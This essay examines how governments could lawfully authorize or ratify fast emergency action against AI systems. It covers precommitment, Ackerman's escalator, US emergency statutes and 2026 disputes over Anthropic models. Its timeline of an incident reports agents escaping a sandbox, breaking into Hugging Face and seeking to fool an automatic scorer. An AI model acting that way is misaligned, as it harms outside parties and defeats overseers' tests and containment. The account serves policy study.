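# Acting fast and legitimately on AI: advance authorization and after-the-fact ratification

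## Why would AI decisions need authorization before or after the fact?

In a constitutional state, officials normally need permission before they act. A legislature debates, amends and passes a bill before officials apply it, and between states a treaty gives this prior permission. In an emergency, though, the harm may become irreversible before anyone can hold a vote. Legal systems have long handled this in two ways. In advance authorization, a legislature, an electorate or a group of states permits a type of emergency measure before any emergency arises. In ratification, an official acts first and the body entitled to authorize the action approves it later. Both matter for advanced AI because a developer could lose control of a system that can copy itself or attack other people's computers, and somebody might have to order a halt within days. It is hard to act that fast and still act legitimately.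 A decision is legitimate if its makers had the right to make it, which means that it is lawful, it has the authority of the people it binds or of their representatives, and those people can challenge it.

### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

An incident in July 2026 provides a real timeline for considering these ideas. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well two of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents (programs that pursue a long task by themselves) in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from July 8 agents exploited a flaw in an internal software server and reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

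Hugging Face caught the intruder and disclosed the attack publicly on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous agent system, said it did not know which model was behind the attack, and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI's staff concluded that the agents were probably their own. The company told the public on July 21.

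On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Jay Obernolte announced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day in a press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Each bill would let a cabinet secretary issue emergency orders against a dangerous AI system, according to the news agency Anadolu for the first and the tracking service BillTrack50 for the second. On August 26 OpenAI published its technical report, and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the agents' behavior.

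The break-in began on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the attack after 5 days, OpenAI traced it to its own agents after 9 days, and the public learned of the agents' role after 10 days. The bills came after 12 days and the reports after 46 days. By early December, about 145 days after the break-in began, Congress had passed neither bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other. An Associated Press story that week, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, said Congress had several proposals but no clear consensus on which of them could become law.

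That pace is ordinary. A US bill has to clear its committees, pass both chambers and get the president's signature. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a narrower bill with support from both parties, went to committee in May 2025. Eighteen months later, Broadband Breakfast notes, the committee had not held a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Elections also reduce the time available to legislate. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the chance to act before the November midterms had almost gone. Any bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one. If the Kill Switch Act were signed, the Department of Homeland Security would have another 90 days to write its rules.

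A faster law probably would not have helped in July. OpenAI already had full authority over its own test and could have stopped it at any hour, but it did not know its agents had left the sandbox until the attack had been over for a week. Even an official with the widest emergency powers would not have known whom to order before July 20, and would have had little left to stop after that. The July incident is better evidence for monitoring and prompt reporting than for new powers to issue orders.

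The case for preparing authority in advance rests on a different kind of incident, one that is still under way when somebody notices it, or that the developer cannot or will not stop. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Some agency would have to take charge, and it would need legal powers over the cloud companies. The paper argues that states must settle such things well before a danger threshold is crossed. In a pilot study, the research team rated government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. The gap was wider for loss of control than for biological or cyber attacks. These ratings are informed opinion about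 where preparation is lacking, and the paper acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since the team did the rating itself, covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and gave each at most two ratings.

Even when the person in charge is competent, emergency measures against an AI system need consent because they can harm other people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers, which operators can install beforehand like trading halts on stock exchanges, from escalating measures against a system that resists control. The escalating measures require deliberate authorization, and the most extreme is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which would cause catastrophic harm to bystanders. People who lose electricity so that someone else's AI model can be stopped have a fair claim to have been asked, or at least represented, at some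 point.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

People mean different things when they call an emergency order legitimate. Some mean that it is legally valid, because a law gave the official the power to issue it and the official stayed within that power. Others mean that it is democratically authorized, because the people it binds, or their representatives, have agreed to measures of this kind. Others mean that the official is answerable afterwards, because a court, a legislature or another body can demand reasons and then reverse the order or impose a penalty.

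In June 2026, the US government moved against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Accounts differ on how far it went. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the government ordered the models shut down and cited national security. Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a milder action, in which the Commerce Department restricted access to the models under its export-control authorities.

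If the export-control statute does cover access to an AI model, the order was legally valid, but that alone would not make it democratically authorized in any strong sense. Congress created export controls to govern what goes abroad and who receives it, and a vote for that is not obviously a vote for taking an AI model out of use. Lieu seems to doubt that existing law is enough, since he told Anadolu that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The order could also be valid without anyone having answered for it, if the company complied without going to court and no committee of Congress ever asked the department for its reasons.

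The separation can take other forms too. If both chambers had passed a resolution calling for the shutdown, but no statute gave any official the power to order it, the order would have had considerable democratic backing and no legal basis. OpenAI's conduct after July 20 comes close to answerability alone. The company published a 37-page account and gave outside researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, although nobody outside the company had ever agreed to the risk. Even this answerability was weak, because the investigators had no power to impose anything, and Forlini reports that OpenAI chose them and asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13.

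### Consent before, during and after

Mechanisms for fast action differ chiefly in when the consent comes.

Some legal arrangements authorize action before an emergency. An official may use a triggered power only after a stated event or finding. Under the Kill Switch Act, for example, the Homeland Security secretary would first have to determine that a listed kind of incident had occurred. A standing delegation gives an official a continuing power to act within stated limits without a new vote, such as the export-control authorities that Commerce used on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. States can also agree on action in advance through a conditional treaty, whose main duties begin only when a stated condition is met. NATO's mutual-defense clause, the best-known example, obliges members to assist a member that has suffered an armed attack.

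Consent can also come during the emergency, if the legislature moves quickly enough. Fast-track legislation takes a bill through all its stages in days under a shortened procedure. On March 9, 1933, during a run on the banks, Congress took up and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening. The legislature can also vote early on an order that is already in force. For example, a secretary might halt a training run under a law by which the halt lapses after ten days unless both chambers vote to keep it.

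Consent, or at least scrutiny, can also come after the fact. Roosevelt had closed the banks on doubtful authority three days before the banking act passed, and Congress also used the act to ratify what he had done. A court can review an order after it takes effect, as the federal appeals court in Washington could under the Kill Switch Act while the company continued to obey. An inquiry establishes what happened and who decided what; the METR and Redwood analysis is a private example. Courts and inquiries do not consent on the public's behalf, but they can make an official answer for an action and sometimes undo it.

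The timing of authorization matters because a legislature is free to refuse before an emergency, but has to guess at what it is permitting. Months afterwards it can know nearly everything, but there may be nothing left to refuse. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) first said, on July 21, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Five weeks later METR and Redwood, who had the transcripts, found that the agents could already manufacture answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, Forlini reports. If Congress had rushed through a law on July 23, it would have relied on the first account. Some House members hope to get reliable information to Congress sooner through a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to act as a rapid-response body that works out the causes of an incident and informs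 Congress's reaction, Lau and colleagues report.

### Four questions to put to any mechanism

Four questions make it possible to compare such different devices: who consented, to what, with what knowledge, and could they still say no?

Who consents matters because the party that agrees is often not the party that bears the consequences. A developer may accept a shutdown order that also cuts off thousands of customers who had no say in it. What they consent to matters because approving an aim is different from approving a particular measure. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which WPXI cites, 64 percent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. That is a clear public mood, but it is not authorization to switch off any particular system. The question about knowledge covers what information the consenting body had, as well as what others withheld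 from it or had not yet discovered. A vote gives that body little real power to refuse if the measure is already irreversible, or if refusal would cause a second disaster. Each of these conditions can be met to a different degree, and a mechanism can satisfy one well and another badly.

OpenAI's decisions before the attack are a useful test case. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after the server crashed, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The agents were on the public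 internet a day later.

A handful of employees consented to continuing a test that they believed was contained, and they knew only part of what was happening. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI could have refused to continue on any of those days, but Hugging Face, whose systems the agents later entered, had no chance to refuse because it did not know the test existed.

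## When does consent given in advance cover what is later done?

The usual argument for consent in advance comes from the theory of precommitment, which the social theorist Jon Elster developed in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will make him want to steer toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders. People who precommit expect to choose badly under pressure, so they set limits while they are calm. Similarly, legislators can debate emergency powers over AI before a disaster and consider what they would never let an official do, because they are unlikely to think about it well in the week after one.

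Ulysses's instructions restrained him and gave the crew limited authority to hold him against his will. The crew could tighten the ropes until the ship had passed the Sirens, but his orders did not authorize them to throw him overboard. An emergency law also grants power and limits it in the same text, and those limits show what the legislature agreed to.

Elster later had doubts about applying the idea to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents or successors, more than themselves. An AI emergency law would mostly bind companies, their customers and future officials. It would be self-binding only in the looser sense that representatives act for the people the law will affect.

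The main objection to advance consent is that people cannot consent to what they could not foresee. On September 14, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined were responsible for the September 11 attacks or had harbored those responsible. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on that authorization to bomb Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and that no member of Congress could have had in mind in 2001. A legislator voting on AI today is in a worse position, because the systems that might cause an emergency in five years do not exist yet.

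A good partial reply is that a legislature can foresee a measure without foreseeing the danger. Members can decide whether they would accept a 30-day suspension of a model without knowing how it will escape. They can weigh the company's lost revenue, its customers' loss of service, and the risk that the order is a mistake, because these are roughly the same whatever the model has done. The reply fails for an authorization of "all necessary force" or anything like it, because the measure is then as unknown as the danger. It also weakens over time. Suspending a model that a few hospitals use is a different act from suspending one that most hospitals depend on, even if the wording of the law has not changed.

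### What kept Roman dictators in check

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two models of emergency power. In the constitutional model, the constitution itself provides for a temporary regime with special powers. This model descends from the Roman dictatorship, which people still cite in debates about emergency powers. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate special powers to the executive. Established democracies now mostly use the legislative model, and any American AI law would too.

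Two elected consuls ran the Roman Republic, and each could veto the other. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator, who would take command without any such veto. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, most admires the rule that the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. This gave consuls a strong reason to resist a dictatorship unless Rome needed one. The dictator's job was to suppress a revolt or repel an attack. He could not start an offensive war, and he depended on the Senate for money. By Ackerman's account, he also had to leave office within six months, and none of about ninety dictators in three hundred years broke that rule.

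That last claim seems to be wrong. *Roman Dictatorship*, by the legal theorist van den Berge, cites the historian Marc de Wilde's finding that six of the 94 recorded dictators appear to have stayed well beyond six months. The surviving sources report no controversy about this and rarely mention a six-month limit at all. The firm version of the rule owes much to Theodor Mommsen, a nineteenth-century scholar who wanted to present Roman public law as a tidy system. On this reading, the Romans' concern was that a dictator should stay no longer than he had to. Seven dictators also changed the constitution by passing laws that altered the structure of government.

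Van den Berge argues that informal norms restrained dictators more than formal limits such as the six-month term did. The most important was *fides*, a duty of good faith that was at once legal, moral and religious. Dictators were still bound by law. The New Rambler's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, a review of a book by the historian Benjamin Straumann, presents the dictatorship as an office within the Roman legal order and subject to its fundamental rules. But on Van den Berge's account, a drafter who copies the six-month term copies the less important restraint. When the shared norms broke down in the first century BC, Sulla and then Caesar used the title of dictator to rule as tyrants.

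The historical correction casts less doubt on the separation between the person who declares the emergency and the person who gains power from it. But this separation is easy to leave out. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Homeland Security secretary both declare the emergency and gain power from it.

### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, was writing after September 11. He feared that each terrorist attack would produce new repressive laws that stayed in force after the panic passed. Modern states cannot replace their leaders with a dictator, he thought, so they need another way to keep emergencies rare and short. He proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which a state of emergency lapses unless the legislature keeps renewing it, by a larger majority each time.

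| Stage | Approval | Duration | Votes in a full US House (435 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | None | One week if the legislature is in session, two at most if not | None |
| First vote | Simple majority | Two or three months | 218 |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months | 261 |
| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months | 305 |
| Every later vote | 80 percent | Two months each | 348 |

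An emergency would reach the 80 percent step after six to eight months, and from then on 88 House members could end it. He did not insist on these intervals. In a shorter version of the argument for The American Prospect, where the first authorization lasts two months and needs both chambers, he wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details".

One reason to require a larger majority each time an emergency is extended, rather than a simple majority, is that the harm grows. Six months in detention without the usual evidence disrupts a life far more than a week does. Another is that a majority party can turn an emergency into an election slogan, which is harder if it needs the opposition's votes to extend the emergency. A president who knows that he will need 60 percent in a few months also has a reason to use his powers carefully from the start.

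It also gives him a reason to hide his mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, and give those committees immediate access to all the government's documents. This affects how much the consenting body knows. If a legislature had acted on OpenAI's first, mistaken account of the July break-in, it would have had the corrected account by a renewal vote two months later.

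South Africa has a simple version of the escalator. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every later extension requires 60 percent. That threshold may not be hard to meet. As Ackerman admits, the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in the previous election, enough to renew an emergency without votes from any other party.

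The design fits AI imperfectly. It allows an emergency only after an actual attack, but the most useful time to halt a model may be before it has hurt anyone. It also relies on the danger fading. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days and one 60-day extension, which Ackerman criticizes because officials will be tempted to break the law if the danger outlasts their powers. His own rule lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency. That is less reassuring for an escaped model than for bombs, which everyone can see. In month seven, experts may disagree about whether the model is still running, and a fifth of the chamber can stop the search.

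### Do the limits bind anyone?

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object, among other things, that Ackerman's proposal leaves the content of the emergency powers to improvisation. They ask whether Congress would define the powers beforehand or when it declares the emergency, or whether the president would define them. Ackerman does say that the powers should serve only relief and prevention, but apart from preventive detention, he describes them in much less detail than the voting. This is a serious gap for consent, because legislators could vote to renew an emergency five times without ever having agreed on what officials may do in it.

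They also think that providing for a formal "emergency" in law encourages politicians to declare one. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the families that the attack did not qualify. Requiring larger majorities in later votes does not help here, because the first vote takes only a simple majority. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under special rules.

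The two authors also suspect that much effective counterterrorism is dull work, such as collating and translating information, and that it calls for "narrow but constant power" instead of a burst of broad authority. This applies fairly well to AI, since monitoring and prompt reporting would have helped more in July than emergency orders. But it is hardly an argument against also having emergency powers, because monitoring can reveal that a model is out of control without giving anyone the authority to stop it.

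A more radical doubt is that even well-drafted legal limits do little in a crisis. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the months after September 11 with the 2008 financial crisis. In both, they argue, Congress gave the executive large new powers, and broad political processes explain the pattern better than legal or constitutional constraints do. They draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. He held that legislatures are too slow for emergencies and cannot describe in advance what an emergency will require.

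To rescue the banks in 2008, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy their bad mortgage assets. Less than two weeks after the law passed in October, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, and in December it agreed to lend money to General Motors and Chrysler. The statute let the Treasury secretary buy almost any financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for market stability, so its wording covered the bank shares, but that doesn't settle whether members of Congress had really agreed to the purchase.

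*The Bound Executive*, a study of emergency powers during the pandemic, is the best empirical reply to Posner and Vermeule. It reports that many legislatures actively oversaw their governments and passed new laws, and that regional governments pushed back against national ones. It argues that theories of the unbound executive generalize from national security crises, where secrecy and fear are greatest. An AI emergency could resemble either a national security crisis or the pandemic. If officials hold the evidence as classified intelligence, Posner and Vermeule's account looks more likely to hold. If the damage is visible at hospitals and banks, many people will have the knowledge and the motive to object.

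Ackerman largely concedes the point about legal text. "Lawyers are cheap," he writes, and a president can always find some who will stretch a definition to fit. But he argues that definitions start to matter once the president has to come back for votes, because wavering members can then cite the gap between the law and the facts as a reason to say no. This seems true whether or not those members act on principle, since anyone who already has a reason to resist can use the limit.

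The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that even in an emergency, officials must be able to justify what they do under legal principles such as fairness and reasoned decision. He holds that judges, legislators and administrators share the work of holding officials to this standard. He therefore disagrees with Oren Gross, who would let officials break the law openly and seek approval afterwards. Dyzenhaus is especially wary of what he calls grey holes, where some legal constraints exist but are so thin that officials can do much as they please. He thinks these can be worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary action look legal. Skeptics answer that grey holes are to be expected, because judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis. That is a fair prediction about judges, but a legislature can still limit officials' discretion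 by writing down what they must show.

### How US courts measure a mandate

American courts have three main ways to decide whether a law authorizes what an official did. Two invented clauses illustrate the differences between these approaches. One would let a secretary take "any necessary measure concerning AI", and the other would let the secretary "suspend a named model for 30 days on a written finding".

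In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's seizure belonged in the last category because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

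Under the 30-day clause, Congress has authorized an order that lasts 30 days. If the government kept the model offline on day 31 without new authority, it would be defying a limit that Congress had set, and a court could tell by counting the days. The open-ended clause sets almost no such limit, so the government could claim Congress's full support for nearly anything. It therefore matters whether Congress may delegate that much power.

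Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, so when it delegates authority it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. This requirement is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the president on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a broad grant to the Federal Communications Commission. Even so, a clause authorizing "any necessary measure concerning AI" might fail, because it does not state what the measure must be necessary for. To uphold the clause, a judge would have to find a purpose elsewhere in the act.

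The 30-day clause has a smaller version of the same defect, because it requires a written finding without saying what the secretary must find. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, one of the 1935 cases, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without specifying when he should do so or what he had to find first. A secretary who only has to write something down is hardly more constrained than that president was. The clause needs to name the fact the secretary must find, and it should settle whether a new order can follow when the 30 days run out.

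Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic and political significance. Broad emergency wording does not always meet that standard. A 2003 law let the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency, but in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) the Supreme Court held that this did not cover canceling about $430 billion of student debt. The Court also read an emergency statute narrowly in its 2026 tariff ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that because of this doctrine, Congress will have to pass new legislation before agencies can restrict dangerous AI models.

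New legislation would not be enough if it used the open-ended clause. A secretary who relied on it to shut down every large data center would have to persuade a court that Congress had clearly meant to allow this, with only the word "any" as evidence. So the clause that seems to grant the most power may be the least reliable in an emergency. The 30-day clause is much safer, at least for the suspension itself, because Congress would have named that exact measure. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, so a drafter would need to decide which steps the secretary can skip.

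A precisely worded authorization may not cover the measures an emergency requires. Suppose that a model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, as in the scenario that Mengesha and colleagues describe. An order suspending the model would bind its developer, who no longer controls the copies, but would not obviously bind the cloud companies that do. The secretary would have to stretch the clause's meaning or go back to Congress. A better law would list several measures separately, perhaps a 30-day suspension for developers and a 72-hour disconnection order for cloud companies, each with its own required finding. Members of Congress could then debate whether to add cutting off electricity, and if they refused, the secretary would know that they had rejected that measure.

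## Which existing powers could stop an AI system within days?

No American statute lists measures against AI in this way. An official who had to stop a model this week would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for sanctions, wars or untrustworthy suppliers. The European Union and China have rules written for AI, while Britain would have to use a general emergency statute.

| Power | Who acts | Required finding | Speed | Duration | Written for AI? |
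|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Same day | One year, renewable | No |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war (for cable networks) | Same day | At most six months past the end of the threat | No |
| US Defense Production Act | President | National defense need | Days | No fixed limit | No |
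| US emergency cyber directive | Homeland Security secretary | Known or suspected threat to federal systems | Hours | Until lifted | No |
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use by certain countries | Same day | Until withdrawn | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Ten working days or more, unless urgent | No fixed limit | Yes |
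| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | King in Council, or a senior minister | Emergency threatening serious damage, with urgent need | Hours | 30 days, renewable | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

### What the American emergency laws reach

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat must come in substantial part from abroad. The act would therefore suit a case involving a foreign company's model, or foreign hackers renting American servers, but it fits badly when an American model has escaped its developer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Treasury sanctions on Russia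 already cover some cloud services, so the act may cover online access to a model. But the act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling makes a broad reading of the president's powers less likely. Mark and Scher say only that emergency powers legislation "may" allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

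Section 706 of the Communications Act sounds more promising, because it lets the president close communications facilities. A national emergency is enough to close radio stations. Congress extended the power to wire facilities in 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, but to use it on them the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. A runaway model with no state behind it is hard to describe as either. The section also covers cables and exchanges more plausibly than the computers connected to them. A president could perhaps cut off a data center, along with all its other customers, while the model kept running inside.

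The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly meant to make companies produce things. It lets the president prioritize defense orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, an allocation order could end a training run by taking a developer's computing capacity for a defense project, but Congress did not design the act to stop companies' activities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the act for the opposite purpose, to compel it to supply its Claude model without the company's usage restrictions.

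Emergency cyber directives are the quickest of these tools and the least controversial, because the government is giving orders to itself. In December 2020, after hackers compromised network software made by SolarWinds, the federal cybersecurity agency told civilian agencies to disconnect it at once and report back by noon the next day. A similar directive could remove a dangerous AI model from federal networks overnight. It could not bind the model's developer or the cloud companies that rent out computers, so in Mengesha and colleagues' scenario it would protect government systems from the escaped model but would not stop the model itself.

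### How Fable 5 went offline

The government used none of those four laws in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to get a license before giving access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

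Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Accounts that describe a shutdown and those that describe only a restriction on access are therefore both partly right.

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

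Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a certain transaction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers but had never used one this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation that covers exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

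The second source poorly fits an order covering every foreigner, whether from Canada or China. Both sources also depend on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members think it lacks that power.

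The best argument for Commerce's position is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If foreigners can extract a model's abilities that way, access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that Commerce's rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Comparing model access to compiled software is fair as a reading of the regulation but less convincing as a description of the danger, since Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models through systematic questioning.

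Even if Commerce is right about exports, Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company able to sort them might have kept Fable 5 running for every American customer, so an export letter is an unreliable way to halt a model. It would not help against a model misbehaving inside its developer's own data center while American staff ran it.

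The people affected also had little information to support an objection. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and it said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Mayer Brown, which had less at stake, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Without a published finding, outsiders could not judge between the two views.

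Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic's statement said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

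### The Pentagon tries procurement law

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in a dispute for months over the company's terms, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow "all lawful uses", and it refused. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

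The first statute, section 3252 of the law governing the military, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three challenged actions. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

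The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action 2–1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant "manipulate" to describe hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. The article itself warns that on the majority's reading, a supplier could become a security risk merely because it can send out software updates.

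So two statutes about much the same danger produced opposite results for the same company because of a few words. The appeals court explained well what "manipulate" can mean by its dictionary definition, but it is much harder to believe that members of Congress voting in 2018 thought they were deciding whether an AI company could put safety limits in its product. The action was legally valid for now, but its democratic authorization was weak.

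The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear it because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

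The two courts also disagreed about how urgently the government needed to act. The California court held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, because the government had not shown that the matter was urgent. The Washington court accepted that the government needed to act quickly and thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough. In April it had already refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the Washington court's view that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". A company fighting a halt order during an AI emergency could expect similar treatment, and probably less sympathy if its model was causing damage at the time.

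Procurement law would not have stopped Claude in any case, because a customer, even a very large one, can only stop buying. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model from its systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers also told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

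### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The AI arrangements the executive branch made in 2026 mostly depend on companies' agreement. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on the release of frontier models, Mayer Brown reports. The order gave no official the power to refuse a release. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press, and calls for internal controls and an external auditor. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which has set a year-end deadline for bringing in the auditors. An auditor who found a model dangerous would still have to persuade the company to turn it off.

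Nonbinding government requests can work quickly when companies fear something worse. On June 26, another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, which it called a short-term step. The Fable 5 letter from two weeks earlier very likely influenced the decision. This kind of pressure can work without legislative authorization, and it leaves courts no order to review. It also works only if the developer still controls the model. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

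### Europe, Britain and China

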